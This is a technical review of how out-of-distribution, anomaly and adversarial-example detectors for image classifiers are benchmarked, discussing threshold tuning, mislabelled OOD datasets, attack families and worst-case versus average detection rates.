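The same advice may be wrong for choosing the threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* with 24 detectors, combining four scoring functions, two network architectures and three normal datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers). Each detector faced nine threats, including unknown classes, blur and adversarial attacks. The study counted a flag as correct if the classifier got the image wrong, whatever the cause.

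For each threat, they chose the threshold using one of four sets of images:

- normal images only
- normal images and the threat under test
- normal images and the other eight threats
- normal images and all nine threats

Normal images alone can be enough to tune a detector because the classifier gets some of them wrong. The CIFAR-100 networks misclassified about 27% of their test images. Tuning this way would be harder on MNIST, where a classifier with 99.4% accuracy makes only about 60 mistakes on 10,000 test images.

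The researchers also needed a measure of how good a threshold is. They began with F1, which combines precision with the true positive rate. But if 90% of the tuning images are errors, flagging everything gives a precision of 90%, a true positive rate of 100% and an F1 of 95%. In 116 of 864 experiments, F1 did choose a threshold that flagged every test image. So they tried balancing the tuning images before computing F1, and separately tried the g-mean,

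√(true positive rate × (1 − false positive rate)),

which is zero for a detector that flags everything.

Thresholds worked best when the researchers tuned them on normal images and the same threat they tested on. A study that tunes and tests on one abnormal source has this advantage, but a user can't count on having it. Tuning on all nine threats together worked no better than tuning on only the other eight.

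Tuning on the pool of other threats worked better than tuning on normal images alone when both used F1, but worse when both used the g-mean. Dang and colleagues then compared normal images tuned with the g-mean against the pool tuned with F1. Normal images did better on the g-mean, and the two were statistically indistinguishable on F1. They therefore recommend tuning on normal images alone, with the g-mean, when the threat is unknown.

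They illustrate the difficulty with a CIFAR-10 detector. In the mixed pool, some altered images that the classifier still labeled correctly had very suspicious scores, while some that it mislabeled had normal scores. A threshold set as a compromise across the pool may not suit any of the individual threats.

This is consistent with Lee and Kang's finding. A pool of OOD datasets can help a detector learn what unfamiliar images have in common, but attacks, blur and unknown classes may have little in common. Dang and colleagues suggest that a pool of closely related threats might work better, but they didn't test one. Their advice is also based on only three normal datasets, although their statistical tests include 216 combinations of detector and threat.

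### Keeping the classes apart

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues require that OOD test images share no classes with the OOD images used for training or validation. For the CIFAR-10 benchmark, they reserve 20 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes for validation and test on the others. They also provide a training set of outliers from 597 classes, which are the 800 ImageNet classes outside Tiny ImageNet minus 203 related to CIFAR. The first version of OpenOOD let the classes of OOD training and test images overlap, and they point out that this turned OOD detection into ordinary supervised classification.

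The rule is weaker than holding out a whole dataset. It stops a detector from passing the test by learning to recognise bottles, but the validation and test images still come from Tiny ImageNet and share its image processing and style. Judging by Lee and Kang's results, this overlap does little harm when researchers choose a single constant, but it could matter a good deal for a detector with a weight for every feature.

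It may also matter for methods such as outlier exposure, which trains the classifier itself to give unconfident answers on outliers. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure with the 597 classes raised AUROC over the ordinary softmax score by 8 points on near-OOD images but by less than 4 on far-OOD ones. One of the two near-OOD datasets, Tiny ImageNet, comes from the same parent collection as the training outliers, so some of the extra gain could come from recognising that collection. The outliers may also help because they resemble near-OOD images.

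### Sources that nobody thought of

A new source of OOD images is only useful if the images really are OOD. *In or Out?* re-examined the OOD datasets used with ImageNet-1K and found that, in some of them, more than half the images contained objects from the classifier's own classes. The researchers then built a new dataset, NINCO, and checked every image in it, which takes far more work than downloading another dataset.

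Even a clean held-out dataset is one the researchers already know and can download, and they may have seen how other detectors perform on it. If they revise their detector after seeing its results there, they have started tuning on the dataset, even if the fitting code never uses an OOD image.

OD-test estimates how well a detector tuned on one public dataset handles another. Lee and Kang note that there is no theoretical guarantee that a rule fitted against one OOD distribution will work on a different one. Public photo datasets also tend to share features, such as a clear subject in good focus. A detector could rely on those features and do well whichever of these datasets researchers used for tuning and testing, but still miss the coffee stains, folded corners or stripes from a faulty scanner that a digit reader in a post office might receive.

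## What varied kinds of abnormal input add

Many authors respond to the worry about using only two datasets by testing their detectors on more kinds of abnormal input. This supports a broader claim about abnormal inputs but not about in-distribution (ID) datasets, because the classifiers and normal images stay the same.

### Sixteen tests on two datasets

Suppose a hospital wants to use a detector on chest X-rays, and the paper that proposed it tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table lists eight kinds of abnormal input that the study could have used. A fooling image is a meaningless pattern evolved until the classifier labels it with high confidence.

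| Kind of abnormal input | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD | Handwritten letter | Photograph of a bottle | Untested |
| Far-OOD | Photograph of a frog | Handwritten 7 | Untested |
| Adversarial | Altered 3 | Altered ship | Untested |
| Corrupted | Blurred 5 | Blurred dog | Untested |
| Ambiguous | 4 or 9 | Distant cat or dog | Untested |
| Misclassified | 7 labelled "1" | Cat labelled "dog" | Untested |
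| Random noise | Grey static | Coloured static | Untested |
| Fooling image | Pattern labelled "8" | Pattern labelled "truck" | Untested |

A study that uses only far-OOD images fills two cells. Using all eight kinds of abnormal input fills sixteen, but the X-ray column is still empty. If the "two datasets" are one normal and one abnormal, the study starts with one cell, and adding more kinds of abnormal input only fills more cells in the same column.

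A new detector that beats its rival in all sixteen cells has still been tested on only two ID datasets. The upper bound on how often it could lose on other ID datasets is therefore 78%, not the 17% that sixteen independent wins would give.

Researchers probably add kinds of abnormal input more often than datasets of normal images because a new kind of abnormal input doesn't require a new classifier. The added kinds are still useful to someone whose normal images resemble CIFAR-10 but who can't predict what will go wrong with them.

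### Sixteen detectors and four kinds of input

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, ran a smaller comparison of 16 detectors. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST as normal datasets and tested ambiguous, adversarial, corrupted and invalid images. The invalid images for each dataset came from the other, so the digit classifiers received images of clothes and vice versa. They trained four network architectures five times each and averaged the results.

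They had to make the ambiguous images themselves because MNIST contains few. Of the 300 test digits that a classifier was least certain about, they judged only a few to be clearly ambiguous. They trained autoencoders on two classes at a time, such as 4s and 9s, and forced them into separate clusters in each autoencoder's internal code. Codes from the gap between the clusters decode into images that mix both classes. Classifiers trained partly on such images chose the more probable label for only 53% of the ambiguous MNIST test images, but ranked it in their top two for 98%.

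Five of the 16 detectors are enough to show the pattern:

- Softmax entropy is high when the classifier spreads its probability over several classes.
- Dissector trains a small classifier on each layer of the network and checks how well the layers support the final answer.
- DSA divides an image's distance from the nearest training image of the predicted class by that training image's distance from the nearest one of another class.
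- MDSA is the Mahalanobis distance from an image's activations to those of the training images in the predicted class.
- The autoencoder flags images that it reproduces badly.

Each cell gives the AUROC on MNIST, then on Fashion-MNIST.

| Detector | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 97% / 92% | 79% / 61% | 78% / 72% | 79% / 74% |
| Dissector | 95% / 88% | 79% / 68% | 76% / 72% | 79% / 75% |
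| DSA | 48% / 31% | 93% / 85% | 87% / 85% | 98% / 90% |
| MDSA | 31% / 32% | 94% / 86% | 87% / 83% | 98% / 95% |
| Autoencoder | 62% / 53% | 95% / 80% | 84% / 77% | 100% / 49% |

Softmax-based detectors were the best at finding ambiguous images on both datasets. DSA did best on corrupted images, though it tied with MDSA on MNIST. For both adversarial and invalid images, the autoencoder did best on MNIST and MDSA did best on Fashion-MNIST. Three detectors based on groups of networks were not tested on adversarial images. None of the other 13 had an AUROC above 68% on all eight combinations of dataset and image type.

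DSA and MDSA score low on ambiguous images partly because Weiss and colleagues put such images into the training set to make the ambiguous test images in-distribution. A detector that looks for unfamiliar images should therefore not flag them. The scores also mean something different on each dataset, because a digit can easily be halfway between a 4 and a 9, but hardly any real object is halfway between a shoe and a bag. Many of the ambiguous clothing images look like one item laid over another.

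A paper that tested three kinds of abnormal input could recommend either softmax entropy or MDSA, depending on which three it used. Averaged over all eight cells, softmax entropy leads MDSA by 79% to 76%, but without the ambiguous images, MDSA leads by 91% to 74%.

The autoencoder's results on invalid images show why testing more kinds of abnormal input can't replace testing more normal datasets. The autoencoder separated clothes from digits perfectly when digits were normal, but did no better than chance when clothes were normal. Testing the MNIST classifier on more abnormal inputs would not have revealed this failure. Weiss and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder trained on complicated images also learns to reproduce simple ones. Density models have the same problem with these two datasets.

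Weiss and colleagues conclude that developers need several different detectors. However, combining detectors can increase false alarms. If each of four detectors wrongly flags 5% of normal images, a system that raises an alarm whenever any of them does could wrongly flag up to 20%.

A developer may also need to know why an image is abnormal. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a system that checks ultrasound images for cancer. If a scan contains an unfamiliar implant, the system should refer it to an expert. If the scan is ambiguous, the system can report a probability so that the patient can decide about further tests. If the image isn't an ultrasound at all, the system should give no answer.

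A detector can have a high AUROC on every kind of OOD input even though its scores are a poor guide to which kind an input is. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared detector scores for several kinds of OOD input to CIFAR-10 networks. AUROCs were high for every kind, but the scores for different kinds overlapped heavily.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

With more kinds of abnormal input, it becomes harder to avoid the question of what counts as a correct flag.

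Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, distinguish out-of-distribution (OOD) detection from what they call out-of-model-scope detection. An OOD detector should flag an input x if it comes from outside the training distribution. An out-of-model-scope detector should flag x if the classifier's answer f(x) differs from the correct answer Ω(x). They argue that safety requires out-of-model-scope detection, and that OOD detection is only a proxy for it.

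Detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs differs from detecting wrong predictions. The model classifies some OOD inputs correctly, and flagging those makes the system less available for no benefit. A perfect OOD detector also accepts every in-distribution input that the model gets wrong.

We can calculate how well a perfect OOD detector would catch errors. The table assumes 10,000 normal and 10,000 abnormal images and uses classifier accuracies from published studies.

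| Normal images | Abnormal images | Errors on normal images | Errors on abnormal images | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Unknown classes | 60 | 10,000 | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Unknown classes | 630 | 10,000 | 94% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unknown classes | 2,700 | 10,000 | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightened CIFAR-10 | 630 | 4,480 | 88% |

In the last row, 55% of the flags would also be unnecessary, because the classifier labels 55% of the brightened images correctly. On MNIST, the two tasks are almost the same for unknown classes, because the classifier makes so few mistakes on normal digits. A researcher who used only MNIST could easily miss the difference.

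Guérin and colleagues made the same calculation on real data. They paired each of three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) with nine OOD datasets: three with unknown classes, three with altered conditions such as blur, and three with adversarial attacks. With two architectures, this gave 54 combinations. For unknown classes, the perfect OOD detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. It did worse on altered and attacked images.

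They then compared six real detectors on both tasks, and the detectors ranked differently on each. One of them, Outside-the-Box, flags images whose features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features. It clearly caught the largest share of the classifier's errors, but it had no such lead on OOD inputs.

Two details weaken the comparison. For the five detectors that needed a threshold, Guérin and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1, which a user couldn't find without labelled abnormal images. They also ran their significance tests on 54 combinations that came from only three ID datasets.

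More recent work supports the distinction between detecting OOD inputs and detecting a classifier's errors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested detectors on 56 models. A detector called GRAM, which checks correlations between a network's activations, separated OOD images from normal ones with an AUROC of about 90%, whether or not the classifier had labelled the normal ones correctly. But GRAM scored 50%, the same as chance, at telling the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites three other studies in which methods optimised for OOD detection were generally poor at catching errors.

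Guérin and colleagues' definition avoids the argument over whether a blurred dog is abnormal, but it makes the correct decision for each image depend on the classifier. If a hospital retrains its classifier, the detector may have to accept an image that it should have flagged before. Papers can report results under both definitions instead of choosing one, since the test images already have labels.

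### When the labels are wrong

*In or Out?* found that the share of mislabelled images varied greatly between OOD datasets. In random samples of 400 images from each, objects from the classifier's own classes appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 25.6% from Textures and 2.5% from a set of plant photographs.

Sometimes a whole category of supposedly abnormal images overlapped with a familiar class. Places has a "hayfield" category, for example, and hay is an ImageNet-1K class. In other images the familiar object was incidental, such as the oranges behind a flying fox. A strong network that recognises the oranges loses points for accepting the image as normal, while a weaker one that misses them gets credit for flagging it.

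In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images labeled "OOD", 570 contain a familiar object. Detector A flags all 430 unfamiliar images and only 5% of those with a familiar object, or about 459 in total. Detector B flags 70% of the unfamiliar images and 30% of those with a familiar object, because it often overlooks small objects in the background. B flags 472 in total, so the benchmark ranks it above A.

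When the researchers removed the mislabelled images, the comparison between detection scores changed. On Species, the share of OOD images that a vision transformer missed fell by 26 percentage points with the softmax score and by 33 with the Mahalanobis score. The mislabelled images had made the Mahalanobis score's advantage look smaller than it was.

Averaging over more datasets doesn't fix this if they have the same fault. Five of the datasets came from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K, and between 20% and 53% of the images in each contained familiar objects.

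A labelling mistake can also affect the images used to fit the detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, preprint, July 2026) describes a test on scanned documents that treated memos as the "OOD" class, even though the network had trained on memos and the normal documents used to fit the detector included them. The AUROC was 33%, and it rose to 91% after Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network.

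An AUROC far below 50% is therefore a good reason to check the labels, although density models can produce one even when the labels are correct. A more specific warning sign, proposed by Balachandran, is that a classifier trained with the OOD labels separates the two groups almost perfectly while every ordinary detector does badly. This sign appeared in only one of 24 standard pairings of normal and OOD data, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and Balachandran attributes it to the difficulty of that pair. The mistake seems easy to make in a home-made test but uncommon in standard ones.

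### Hard photographs and blank images

*In or Out?* introduces NINCO, a dataset of 5,879 checked images in 64 classes, and reports results for each class because averages hide large differences. The best combination tested, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, missed 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often mistook for sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it mistook for bagels. The fur seals were recognisable, since a network trained on the larger ImageNet-21K labelled 92% of them correctly.

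They also built 17 sets of simple synthetic images, which they call unit tests after the small checks that programmers run on software. These include plain black, white and grey images, which a camera might produce if it broke or something covered the lens. A detector fails a unit test if it accepts more than 10% of the synthetic images as normal when it is set to accept 95% of normal images. The share of synthetic images it accepts is its false positive rate, because normal images count as positive here.

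The table shows the share of inputs accepted by the Mahalanobis score and by ViM, which combines features with the classifier's outputs. The ConvNeXt network was trained only on ImageNet-1K, and the vision transformer was first trained on ImageNet-21K.

| Network and detector | Black | White | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% |
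| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt, ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt, softmax | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ViM and the Mahalanobis score were among the better detectors for natural photographs, yet each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. Researchers should therefore test the easy kinds of input too, because a detector that handles the hard ones may still fail on them. These tests also take little work to set up. Anyone can make a set of black images for MNIST, for example, although this might be one of the harder tests because MNIST's images have black borders.

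### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Some researchers think that no choice of test inputs will rescue the usual detectors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that the problem lies in using a classifier trained only on ID classes:

1. A classifier learns the features that separate its own classes. A network that distinguishes cars from trucks has no reason to learn what separates either of them from a dog.
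2. A feature-based detector measures whether an image's features are far from those of the training images. An unfamiliar image can have familiar features.
3. An uncertainty-based detector measures whether the classifier is unsure which of its labels to give. It can be unsure about a normal image and sure about an unfamiliar one.
4. Neither measurement tells us whether the image came from a different distribution, so some errors will remain however well researchers refine the score.

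Part of the evidence for the second step comes from a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the normal images with an AUROC of only 54%.

The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and OOD images, to estimate the best that any feature-based detector could do. On ImageNet-1K, its AUROC was below 95% even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, and real detectors did worse. Keeping only the most useful feature directions improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a user who doesn't know what abnormal inputs to expect can't choose the right directions.

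The third step used ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. Networks were unusually uncertain about these photographs, even though the images were in-distribution, and uncertainty separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Uncertainty scores did no better than chance on the "striped" images from Textures. A labelling problem may partly explain this result, since *In or Out?* notes that the striped images often show zebras, which are an ImageNet-1K class.

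Of the remedies they considered, adding an "anything else" class worked only when the OOD images in training resembled those in the test. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their tests with unknown classes but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes. They agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps, but do not accept that it removes the problem.

The word "irreducible" is too strong for the remaining errors. A linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find in the same features, so its errors don't set a limit for every possible detector.

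The best reply, though, is that a detector can be useful even if it doesn't detect what it is named for. Someone deciding whether to trust a classifier's answer has good reason to check how uncertain the classifier is. A second score can then be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this by accepting an answer only if one score suggests that the image is familiar and another suggests that the label is right.

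Li and colleagues found that on OpenOOD, adding an OOD score to softmax confidence gave notable gains when the abnormal images were far-OOD, but only marginal gains when they were near-OOD. The usual scores seem to be decent substitutes for the right question only when abnormal images look very different. The size of the gains should be read with some caution, because they report the best F1 over all pairs of thresholds, which by construction can't be lower than the best F1 with one score.

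In a study with two ID datasets, a detector's success on far-OOD images and random noise is little evidence of how well it detects near-OOD images, even if the study includes several of these easier tests.

### A detector for several kinds of anomaly

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, presented breadth as their detector's main advantage. They wanted one method to detect OOD images, adversarial examples, random noise and fooling images, since a user can't know in advance which will arrive.

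For each class, the detector draws one boundary around the training images in an early layer's feature space and another in the space of the classifier's raw outputs. It scores a new image against both boundaries for its predicted class and averages the scores. The early layer is meant to catch images that look strange, and the raw outputs are meant to catch attacked images, which look normal until the network has processed them further.

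The fooling images were a useful addition to the tests. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the softmax score and ODIN detected no fooling images on any of the five networks, while the new detector caught at least 97%. The networks classified these images with at least 99.9% confidence, so a confidence score could hardly have detected them.

Zhao and colleagues used three ID datasets. The table counts how often their detector had the highest AUROC outright among those they compared.

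| Abnormal inputs | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD images | 1 of 2 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Adversarial examples | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Noise and fooling images | 2 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The claim that the detector catches all these kinds of input overstates the results. Against one attack on a CIFAR-10 network, it caught only 16% of the altered images, though competing detectors caught even fewer. The detection rate depends heavily on the kind and strength of the attack.

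Zhao and colleagues also say that their method doesn't depend on any known OOD set or attack, but they used a mixture of OOD images to choose the early layer. They settled on equal weights for the two scores after a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10 that included several of the OOD datasets, noise and attacks they later used as tests. OD-test was meant to prevent this kind of tuning, though tuning so few settings may not have inflated the results much.

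The house numbers were the most informative addition. The detector won 8 of 15 comparisons on adversarial examples from MNIST and CIFAR-10, so a reader who saw only those results might have thought it a reasonable first choice against attacks. On the house numbers, the third ID dataset, it won 1 of 10, with the same five attacks and two types of network as on CIFAR-10.

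## What varied adversarial examples add

Many two-dataset studies test a detector against several adversarial attacks to broaden their evidence. Attacks differ from other abnormal inputs because someone chooses them, so a detector that catches most of the attacks in a study can still be of little use against a person who picks one it misses.

### How attacks differ

Different attacks limit different measures of how much an image changes, and a change can be large by one measure and small by another. For example, MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 255, so changing a single pixel from 0 to 255 is a small change by the number of pixels altered but the largest possible by the maximum change to any pixel.

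| Measure | One pixel changed by 200 | All 784 pixels changed by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed (L0) | 1 | 784 |
| Total size, as a Euclidean distance (L2) | 200 | 280 |
| Largest change to any pixel (L∞) | 200 | 10 |

An attack with an L∞ limit of 16 could spread a faint haze over the whole digit but couldn't add a single bright dot. A detector that looks for isolated dots might therefore miss every such attack.

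Attacks also differ in how thoroughly they search. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the classifier's error, then changes every pixel in that direction by the same amount in one step. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this in many smaller steps, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, and DeepFool searches for the nearest point at which the classifier's answer changes.

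A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, while an untargeted one can produce any wrong label. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) note in their review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* that targeted attacks need larger changes and succeed less often. They tested only untargeted attacks, whereas Carlini and Wagner tested only targeted ones, so the detection rates in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

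Finally, attackers differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, while in a black-box attack, they can only send it images and see its answers. Neither term specifies whether the attacker knows about the detector, so a paper can report good results against "white-box attacks" without testing any attacker who does.

### Six attacks from one family

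If two detectors are equally good and six attacks are independent tests, a given detector has a 1/64 chance of beating the other on all six. If the attacks are so similar that winning on one means winning on all, the chance is 1/2. Most sets of attacks fall between these extremes, and FGSM, BIM and PGD are closely related.

Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors against 19 white-box attacks on MNIST, counting different sizes of the same attack separately. One detector, NSS, was trained on PGD examples and checks whether neighbouring pixels vary as they do in natural images.

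| Attack on MNIST | Share caught by NSS |
|---|---|
| FGSM, three sizes | 100% |
| BIM, three sizes | 100% |
| PGD with an L∞ limit, two sizes | 100% |
| PGD with other limits, six versions | 62–99% |
| DeepFool | 98.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, three versions | 2–59% |
| JSMA, which changes few pixels | 0.01% |

NSS caught an average of 77% of adversarial examples across 19 attacks, with no false positives. But 14 of those attacks were versions of FGSM, BIM or PGD. If those 14 count as one family, and Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and JSMA as one each, the average falls to 53%.

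*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) shows the same pattern. It reports macro-F1, a score that weights normal and attacked images equally, for a detector trained only on FGSM. The detector averaged 99% on other gradient-based attacks but reached 84% on TIPIM, which the paper treats as a physical rather than digital attack.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a preprint, describes a detector trained on PGD and tested on four other attacks across three datasets. The detector did well on all four and, in most configurations, best on AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines four attacks, two of them variants of PGD, so one would expect this result even from a detector that had mostly learned to recognise PGD.

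Some studies train a single detector on a mixture of attacks and then report its results on each. RAID's 99% detection rate came from this kind of training. *NeuroTrace* (2026) also does this but warns that it doesn't test whether a detector can handle unseen attacks. To test that, it trains on white-box attacks and tests on black-box ones, then does the reverse. *FeatureLens* (2025) keeps training and test attacks apart in 16 pairings drawn from four attacks. This is stricter than training on all the attacks, but the four include FGSM and PGD, which are related, so some pairings are easier than others.

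### Why the worst case matters

Suppose a detector catches 86% to 94% of the adversarial examples from each of five attacks, averaging 90%, but only 10% of those from a sixth attack that the study left out.

| Situation | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Five tested attacks, equally common | 90% |
| All six attacks, equally common | 77% |
| An attacker who always uses the sixth | 10% |

An average over the six attacks can be misleading, because once an attacker discovers that the sixth one works, every attack may be of that kind. An average would be reasonable for six sources of OOD images, because coffee-stained forms, for example, don't become more common when a detector misses them. If the sixth source supplied 1% of the images, the detector would catch about 89% of all the images.

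The detector with the higher average can also be the worse choice. Suppose a second detector catches 70% of the examples from each of the six attacks. Its average is lower, 70% against 77%, but an attacker who picks the best attack against each detector gets past the second 30% of the time and past the first 90% of the time.

Attackers may also get several attempts. If someone tries each of the five tested attacks once, and the detector's successes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

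1 − 0.94 × 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.88 × 0.86 ≈ 41%.

The lowest detection rate in a study is therefore more useful than the average, but it is only an upper limit on the true worst case, because adding an attack can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. An attack from a new family is more likely to lower it than another version of PGD.

One objection is that real attackers can't choose freely among attacks. Many will download a standard tool and use whatever it offers, and some attacks take too many queries or change the image too visibly. If a company knew how often its users sent each attack, it could use a weighted average of its detection rates to work out what share it currently catches. Detector studies don't have these figures, and giving equal weight to every attack in a software library doesn't replace them. Even accurate figures could go out of date as soon as attackers learned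 what worked.

### Strong and weak attacks

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 experiments show how much testing on weak attacks can overstate a detector's performance. One of the ten detectors they tested was a small network attached to the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. It caught 99% of images altered by FGSM or JSMA. Against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of normal images.

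They found this detector hard to train, so part of the drop may come from poor training. But the dropout detector also got worse on MNIST. It caught 96% of images altered by FGSM or JSMA, with under 1% false positives, but only 75% of those altered by the stronger attack. FGSM changes every pixel slightly and JSMA changes a few pixels a lot, so a study that used both would have had some variety. It would still have missed the problem, because both attacks are weak.

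An attack can also fail because the researchers designed it badly. When Carlini and Wagner first designed an attack to evade the dropout detector, the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They worked out why and revised the attack, which then succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust. Researchers who test their own detector have less reason to make a second attempt.

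### When the attack and the dataset change together

The hidden-layer detector did well in its original study on ImageNet and badly when Carlini and Wagner tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attack changed as well as the datasets. The original study used an older attack called L-BFGS, and Carlini and Wagner used their own, so the worse result does not by itself show that the detector fails to generalise across datasets.

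The detector works in stages and flags an image if any stage does. The complete detector wrongly flagged 92% of normal images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, but the cause isn't clear from these results. Testing it against the older attack on MNIST would help. If it did as well there as it had on ImageNet, the stronger attack would be the likely cause. Other detectors got worse when only the attack changed, so I suspect the attack explains a good part of the drop here too.

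Newer studies often avoid this problem. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) includes one test that changes the dataset and another that changes the attack. It also sets the threshold using only normal images, with a target false positive rate of 2%, so the threshold doesn't depend on knowing the attack.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), a preprint, trained detectors on fast-gradient and PGD attacks against one network, then tested them on the Carlini-Wagner attack against both that network and a different one. One competing detector caught 90% of the attacked images on the original network and 91% on the other. But its accuracy fell from 90% to 73.5%, which means that its false positive rate rose from about 10% to 44%. Testing more attacks on the original network would not have revealed this increase.

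### Sixteen OOD detectors under attack

People sometimes assume that an OOD detector will also catch adversarial examples, since both are abnormal. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested this with 16 post-hoc detectors and four attacks: PGD, FGSM, DeepFool and masked PGD. Masked PGD alters only one patch of the image, but the change can be visible. All four attacks targeted only the classifier, not the detector.

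The table gives AUROCs for five of the detectors, first on CIFAR-10 and then on ImageNet-1K. Relative Mahalanobis is a variant that subtracts an image's distance to the average of all the training images.

| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 44% / 4% | 81% / 70% | 87% / 61% | 75% / 22% |
| KNN | 69% / 56% | 82% / 68% | 86% / 58% | 75% / 48% |
| ASH | 31% / 0.2% | 71% / 70% | 75% / 61% | 64% / 8% |
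| Mahalanobis | 84% / 99.95% | 79% / 53% | 80% / 49% | 70% / 90% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 83% / 95% | 81% / 73% | 86% / 65% | 76% / 51% |

Twelve of the 16 detectors had AUROCs below 6% against PGD on ImageNet-1K, so they nearly always rated attacked images as more normal than unattacked ones. PGD keeps increasing the classifier's error after its answer has changed, which tends to make the classifier very confident in the wrong answer. DeepFool stops near the point where the answer changes, so the classifier is often unsure. That uncertainty probably explains why the plain softmax score did better than all 15 other detectors against DeepFool on CIFAR-10.

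Testing a detector against only one attack can be misleading. On ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis detector was almost perfect against PGD but no better than chance against DeepFool. It was also the weakest of the five detectors compared earlier on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that detectors tend to do well on either attacks or natural changes, but rarely both, and they judge all 16 inadequate against attacks.

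Worst-case performance also varies between datasets. On CIFAR-10, relative Mahalanobis had the highest worst-case AUROC of the 16 detectors, at 76%. It also ranked first on ImageNet-1K, but with only 51%. A researcher who ran all four attacks on CIFAR-10 alone would have thought it a reasonable choice. The network and the maximum perturbation size also differed between the datasets, so the images may not be the only cause of the drop.

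Aldahdooh and colleagues found equally large differences between MNIST and CIFAR-10. One detector they tested was feature squeezing, which simplifies an image and flags it if the classifier's output changes too much. It caught an average of 95% of adversarial examples across 19 attacks on MNIST but 44% across 18 attacks on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of about 5% on both. Its lowest detection rate was 67% on MNIST and 0.2% on CIFAR-10, so its results on digits, even with many attacks, were a poor guide to its performance on photographs.

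### Inputs that are both unfamiliar and altered

An attacker can start with an out-of-distribution (OOD) image instead of a normal one. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, altered OOD images so that a CIFAR-10 classifier would confidently give them a label the attacker chose. For example, the classifier might label an altered handwritten digit "airplane".

They tested ODIN and a confidence-calibrated classifier, which learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes when an image is unfamiliar. Both accepted 95% of normal images. ODIN caught more than 78% of the unaltered images from every OOD source. The table shows the share of OOD images that each detector missed after the attack changed each pixel by at most 16 out of 255.

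| Source of the OOD images | ODIN | Confidence-calibrated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 97.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 (photographs) | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 98.7% | 45.4% |
| MNIST | 99.8% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 4.2% | 21.9% |

Both detectors identify unfamiliar images by the classifier's low confidence. The attack raises that confidence, so it didn't need to target the detector separately. In one comparison, the classifier's mean confidence was 53% on unaltered OOD images and 100% on altered ones.

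A study could test a detector on unaltered OOD images and altered normal images, find that it does well on both, and still miss this weakness. The choice of OOD source also matters. MNIST was the worst source for ODIN and the best for the calibrated classifier, so a study that paired CIFAR-10 only with MNIST would have greatly exaggerated the difference between the two methods on photographs.

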